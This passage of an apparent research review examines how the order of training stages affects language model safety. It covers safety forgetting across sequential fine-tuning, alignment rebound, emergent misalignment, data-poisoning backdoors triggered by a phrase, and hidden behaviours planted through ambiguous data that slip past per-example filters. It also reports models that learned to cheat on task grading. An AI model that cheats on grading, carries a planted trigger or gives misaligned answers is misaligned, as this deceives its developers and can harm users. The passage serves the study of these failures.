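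To test whether the order matters, an experimenter could train one model on the documents and then the cheese transcripts, a second on the transcripts and then the documents, and a third on a mixture of the two. Neither Li and colleagues nor the follow-up studies seem to have reported such a test.

The result is hard to predict. If a model has already learned the cheese preferences, little loss remains on the transcripts, and later documents might teach it facts about an assistant without changing its own reasons. But Tice and colleagues' documents affected base models most when they came last.

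The closest available experiment is a side test by Baines and colleagues on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model was trained on 16 million tokens of documents either before 100 million tokens of general instruction tuning or after the first 90 million of them. Both versions ended with identical ship-assignment examples, so the documents still came before the fine-tuning meant to bring out their values. Baines and colleagues draw no conclusion about order from this test.

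A third version, called grafting, trained one copy of the base model on the documents and another on the instructions, then added both sets of weight changes to the base model. Baines and colleagues found in early experiments that grafting was a good substitute for training in sequence. Since adding the changes in either order gives the same result, this suggests that the order of the two stages may not matter much.

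McDougall and colleagues found that a trained model's behavior was much more likely to break down in strange ways when they fine-tuned it on the new conversations about traits alone, in a separate last phase, than when they mixed those conversations with the ordinary chat data. This was a practical observation rather than a controlled comparison.

There is also a safety argument for putting the documents before any chat training. A base model doesn't yet have an identity as an assistant, so it might later accept the description in the documents as a fact about itself. A model that already has information about being an AI in training might instead learn which behavior its developers want and produce it without adopting the values. Li and colleagues gave the documents to Qwen models that had already been through ordinary post-training, and the models' behavior still improved. However, the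 email test doesn't distinguish between models that adopted the values and models that only learned which behavior their developers wanted.

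## Fine-tuning stages in a different order

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant several more times, for instance to teach it a programming task and then a new subject. Each round can weaken the safety behavior the model learned in post-training, even if the new examples are harmless. Because fine-tuning takes little compute, researchers can run the same stages in every possible order and measure how much of the safety behavior remains.

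### Three tasks in six orders

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three tasks, one after another. The tasks were writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples each. For each task, they trained an adapter and merged it into the model before starting the next. After the last task, they gave the model 240 harmful requests, and another model judged whether it had complied.

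The table shows how often it did. Before any of this training, Mistral complied with 52.1 percent of the requests and Llama with 5.8 percent. The columns with replay come from a second set of runs, which also included some safety examples in every stage.

| Order of the tasks | Mistral | Mistral, with replay | Llama | Llama, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
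| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 1.2% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 6.2% | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 8.3% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 2.1% |

Within each column, every run started from the same model and used the same examples equally often, so only the order differed. Without replay, every order made both models less safe, but the final rates differed by up to 18 percentage points for Mistral and 33 for Llama. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps, because when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the first order with three seeds, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama.

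Much of the difference depended on which task came last. Llama's average rate was 47.7 percent when science was last, 30.9 percent when summaries were last and 22.1 percent when code was last. Mistral's averages had the same ranking, and a second seed reproduced it.

The same task could even improve or reduce safety depending on when it came. Training on code raised Llama's rate from 5.8 to 30.4 percent when it came first, but lowered it from 38.8 to 24.6 percent when it came after summaries and science. Llama's rate was between about 20 and 30 percent right after the code stage, wherever that stage came. Science questions raised the rate by less than 5 points as the first task, but by 13 and 22 points as the last. A developer therefore can't calculate the overall change in safety by adding up a fixed effect for each task.

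Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also cite a simpler, two-stage experiment by Ung and colleagues. Their paper, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), found that safety suffered more when task training followed safety training than in the reverse order. That could simply be because the last stage has a strong influence. In the six-order experiment, safety training always came first, and only the order of the harmless tasks varied.

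This kind of forgetting can also happen when every round of fine-tuning covers the same subject. In a separate test, three rounds of fine-tuning on code alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

### What replay changed

For the runs with replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to each task, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The examples came from a public dataset, so they stood in for the models' original safety data. The runs in the table above combined two ways of using such examples. One trains the model on the written answers. The other trains it to give possible next tokens the same scores as it did before fine-tuning, whatever the written answer is.

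With this combination, the gap between the best and worst orders shrank to 2.6 points for Mistral and 1.3 for Llama, partly because rates this close to zero leave little room for differences. But order also mattered less when Mistral only had to match its old scores, even though it still complied with 46.7 percent of harmful requests on average. The standard deviation across three orders was 3.8 points, compared with 10.1 without replay.

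The next table gives averages over the same three orders. The harmless requests in it sound dangerous, and a good assistant should answer them.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
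| Written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching old scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Without replay, both models answered more requests, harmful and harmless alike. Training on the written answers made Mistral refuse most of the harmless requests as well. Matching the old scores kept each model close to its original behavior, including its faults. With both methods, the share of harmless requests that Mistral refused still varied from 56.0 to 67.8 percent, depending on the order of the tasks.

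Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so a developer who measured only those scores would have missed these differences. DatologyAI and Feng et al. found that early exposure in pretraining can also protect against forgetting.

### Safe, unsafe and safe again

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested what remains of a training stage after a later one has reversed its effects. They used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B that had been through a short round of general instruction tuning. Each model trained first on safe answers to risky requests, then on unsafe answers, then on safe answers again. Each stage used a set of 8,192 examples and the same constant learning rate.

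During the unsafe stage, the models quickly returned to their original safety level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. The reverse also happened when Huang and colleagues trained models on bad advice until they showed emergent misalignment. A few steps on good advice then removed most of the misalignment.

The name for this effect, "rebound", comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), in which Ji and colleagues describe a tendency of fine-tuned models to move back towards their pretraining behavior when further training pushes them in the opposite direction from the earlier fine-tuning. They explain this by treating the model as a compressed form of its training data.

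Huang and colleagues derive the effect from the gradient instead. In their simplest case, an answer consists of one token and training on one answer doesn't affect similar ones. Suppose the model gives a safe answer with probability S. Let pᵢ be the share of its safe answers that take form i, and qⱼ the share of its unsafe answers that take form j. One part of the change in safety is then proportional to

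R = −S Σ pᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ qⱼ²

The sum of the pᵢ² is 1 if the model always refuses in the same way, and 0.1 if it uses ten refusals equally often. At S = 0.9, with ten equally common unsafe answers, R is −0.89 for the model with one refusal and −0.08 for the model with ten. A second part depends on the training data and pushes towards the answers in it. The two parts cancel if the data match what the model already produces.

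This predicts that narrow safety training is easier to undo. To test it, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers: a single fixed refusal, ten different refusals, ordinary safe answers, and safe answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on less varied answers reached a lower level of safety. Even starting from the same level as the others, they lost safety faster, including when the second stage consisted of general instructions unrelated to safety. The second stage was the same for all four sets, so its effect depended on the training before it.

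The formula depends only on the model's current answers. In this simple form, it explains why a one-sided model is easy to push back, but not why the model would return to its pretraining behavior in particular.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the unsafe stage had erased the effects of the first one. For each model, they found the step in the second stage at which its safety rate was within half a percentage point of its rate before any safety training. They then trained the model from that step on safe answers again. The longer a model's first stage had lasted, the faster it became safe again. They found the same pattern with bad advice and with positive and negative film reviews.

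The models already differed measurably before the third stage. Before any safety training, Gemma-2-2B gave each token of the safe answers a probability of about 0.25 (a geometric mean, averaged over three seeds). At the matched point in the second stage, the probability was 0.32 if the first stage had lasted 128 steps and 0.35 if it had lasted 1,024. A pull towards pretraining could explain why safety fell, but it can't by itself explain why equally safe models differed in this probability.

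The models with a longer first stage had also trained on more safe text in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. Some of the remaining difference may also come from memorized wording, because the researchers measured probabilities on the same answers they had used for training. But as in the music experiments, models with equal scores responded differently to further training. The results with bad advice suggest that after a developer repairs a misaligned model, a little more bad data could quickly bring the problem back.

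### Traces of order inside the model

The six-stage experiment in *Fresh in memory* looked for traces of training order that don't depend on any change in behavior. Each stage covered a different group of famous people under invented names. The researchers then asked the model about the people and averaged its internal activity for each group. Along one direction in that activity, the six averages lay in exactly the order of training.

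When the researchers repeated an earlier stage at the end, that stage's group moved to the "most recent" position. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved the group in that direction. The position therefore reflects both how recently and how much the model trained on a group.

The researchers then trained the model on all six groups shuffled together for another 30 passes. A classifier's accuracy at telling the first group from the last fell from over 90 percent to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of the drop came in the first few passes, and accuracy then stayed nearly level. When the researchers shuffled the groups from the start instead, classifiers did no better than guessing.

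Further training on the same mixture therefore only partly erased the effects of the earlier order. The researchers had switched off weight decay, so these effects might have faded further under more typical settings.

Differences in the model's confidence or in the overall strength of its activity didn't fully explain the trace. In a version with two stages, the researchers also fine-tuned the model to name the stage in which it had learned about each person. It answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for people not included in that fine-tuning. It is unknown whether models use such information without being trained to. The largest model in these tests had 8 billion weights.

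Internal traces can also be a poor guide to behavior. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction linked to refusal in their models' activity. In Mistral, matching the old scores kept this direction almost unchanged (a cosine of 0.976 between old and new), but the model still answered 46.7 percent of harmful requests. Training on written answers changed the direction much more (a cosine of 0.718), and the model answered only 1.0 percent.

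In Llama, training on written answers also seems to have changed how refusal works. Removing the direction from the original model's activity stopped 69 percent of its refusals. After fine-tuning on the written answers, removing the new model's own direction stopped only 6 percent. Llama still refused harmful requests after this training, but its refusals no longer depended much on the measured direction. The researchers looked at only one layer, so another direction or layer might account for the rest.

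### Harmful and harmless data, mixed or in turn

If harmful examples have made a model misbehave, a developer can add harmless ones to the same dataset or fine-tune the model on them afterward. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested both remedies on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with insecure code as the harmful data and ordinary helpful conversations as the harmless data.

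They asked the models eight open questions that often bring out emergent misalignment, then repeated them with an instruction to format the answer like code. This format was harmless in itself, but it resembled the insecure examples.

Mixing seemed to work as long as the questions were not in the code-like format. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code. With the code-like format, the rate was 25.0 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the examples were insecure. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 43.3 and 31.2 percent.

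Training on the two datasets one after the other left the same kind of problem, but a much smaller one. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers, but after training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, it gave them 0.41 percent of the time with the code-like format, about ten times as often as without that format.

Dubiński and colleagues' results don't show that giving a model the data in turn is safer than mixing it. They don't report using matching amounts of data in the two arrangements, so the difference can't be credited to order. They also averaged over three seeds per setting, which is few for a behavior that Schreiber and Goldstein found in some runs of a model and not in others.

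A larger study that Dubiński and colleagues cite suggests that much more misalignment can remain after later safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing order alone in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied behavior that an attacker plants through the training data, such as complying with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the planted examples spread evenly through the run, all at the beginning or all at the end. Each arrangement used the same amounts of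 data and a constant learning rate, and the results are medians of five runs.

The planted behavior was strongest when the examples were spread evenly. When the examples came first, long training on harmless data afterward almost eliminated the behavior. When they came last, the behavior was strong with many examples and weak with few. Late examples had much less effect when the learning rate fell during training, as in pretraining.

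The last position was not the strongest, so the most recent data does not always have the most influence. Souly and colleagues suspect that training on harmless data had changed the model in a way that made the planted behavior harder to learn, which they describe as path dependence. In support, they found that the late examples were more effective when the model had done less training on harmless data beforehand. However, the paper is inconsistent about the early position. According to the text, a small set of examples worked at the beginning but not at the end, but according to a caption, the early position was mostly ineffective.

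Their pretraining experiments gave mixed evidence of path dependence. They took checkpoints of a Pythia model from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from the middle and from near the end, and trained each on the same planted examples at the same learning rate. The model learned the behavior about equally quickly from all three, so the amount of text it had already seen made little difference.

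In another test, Souly and colleagues planted the behavior in three models, using a different arrangement for each. Right after this training, all three models showed the behavior almost every time. It then faded at different rates during further training on ordinary text. The researchers draw no conclusion about the cause from only three cases.

### When the effects of examples don't add up

The influence of harmful examples also depends on which harmless examples accompany them. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that taught a model almost nothing on its own taught it a hidden behavior once the researchers added clean examples.

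In a harmless demonstration, Clarke and colleagues generated the first dataset with a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German, although the data contained no German words. A model trained on this dataset still answered in English. They then added similar data from the ordinary model. After training on both datasets, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt contained a cue from the first dataset, and never when it didn't. Training on the first dataset alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

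Clarke and colleagues also saw a smaller effect with misaligned behavior. They trained a model on examples of cheating on a task's grading, each with an instruction to care only about the grade. Under that instruction, 6.7 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from 4.3 percent before training. When clean examples replaced most of the cheating ones, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. The total number of examples stayed the same, so additional training can't explain the rise. Without the instruction, the rate stayed near its original level.

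Their explanation is that the first dataset is ambiguous. Its cue always appears with a particular kind of task, so either could account for the unusual behavior. The clean examples contain the same kind of task without the cue or the behavior, which makes the cue the better explanation.

A Bayesian learner would draw the same conclusion whichever dataset came first. Suppose it starts with three possibilities: nothing causes the behavior (98 percent), the task does (1.9 percent), or the cue does (0.1 percent). One dataset alone rules out "nothing" and raises the cue's probability to 5 percent. The clean dataset alone rules out the task and leaves the cue at about 0.1 percent. Together, they leave only the cue, at 100 percent.

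The researchers shuffled both kinds of examples together, so Clarke's result is about the mixture of data and gives no evidence that order matters. It is compatible with the view that a dataset determines a model's behavior, but it counts against the stronger assumption that one can measure the effect of each example separately and add up the results. In the German experiment, each dataset had no effect alone, so adding their effects would have wrongly predicted no effect for the combination.

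This is a problem for safety filters that judge training examples one at a time, and for tests that train a model on a suspicious dataset by itself. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and adapters, so it's unclear how often the effect occurs by accident in large training runs. They also didn't train on the two datasets one after the other, and a network trained that way might forget the first dataset before the second could resolve the ambiguity.
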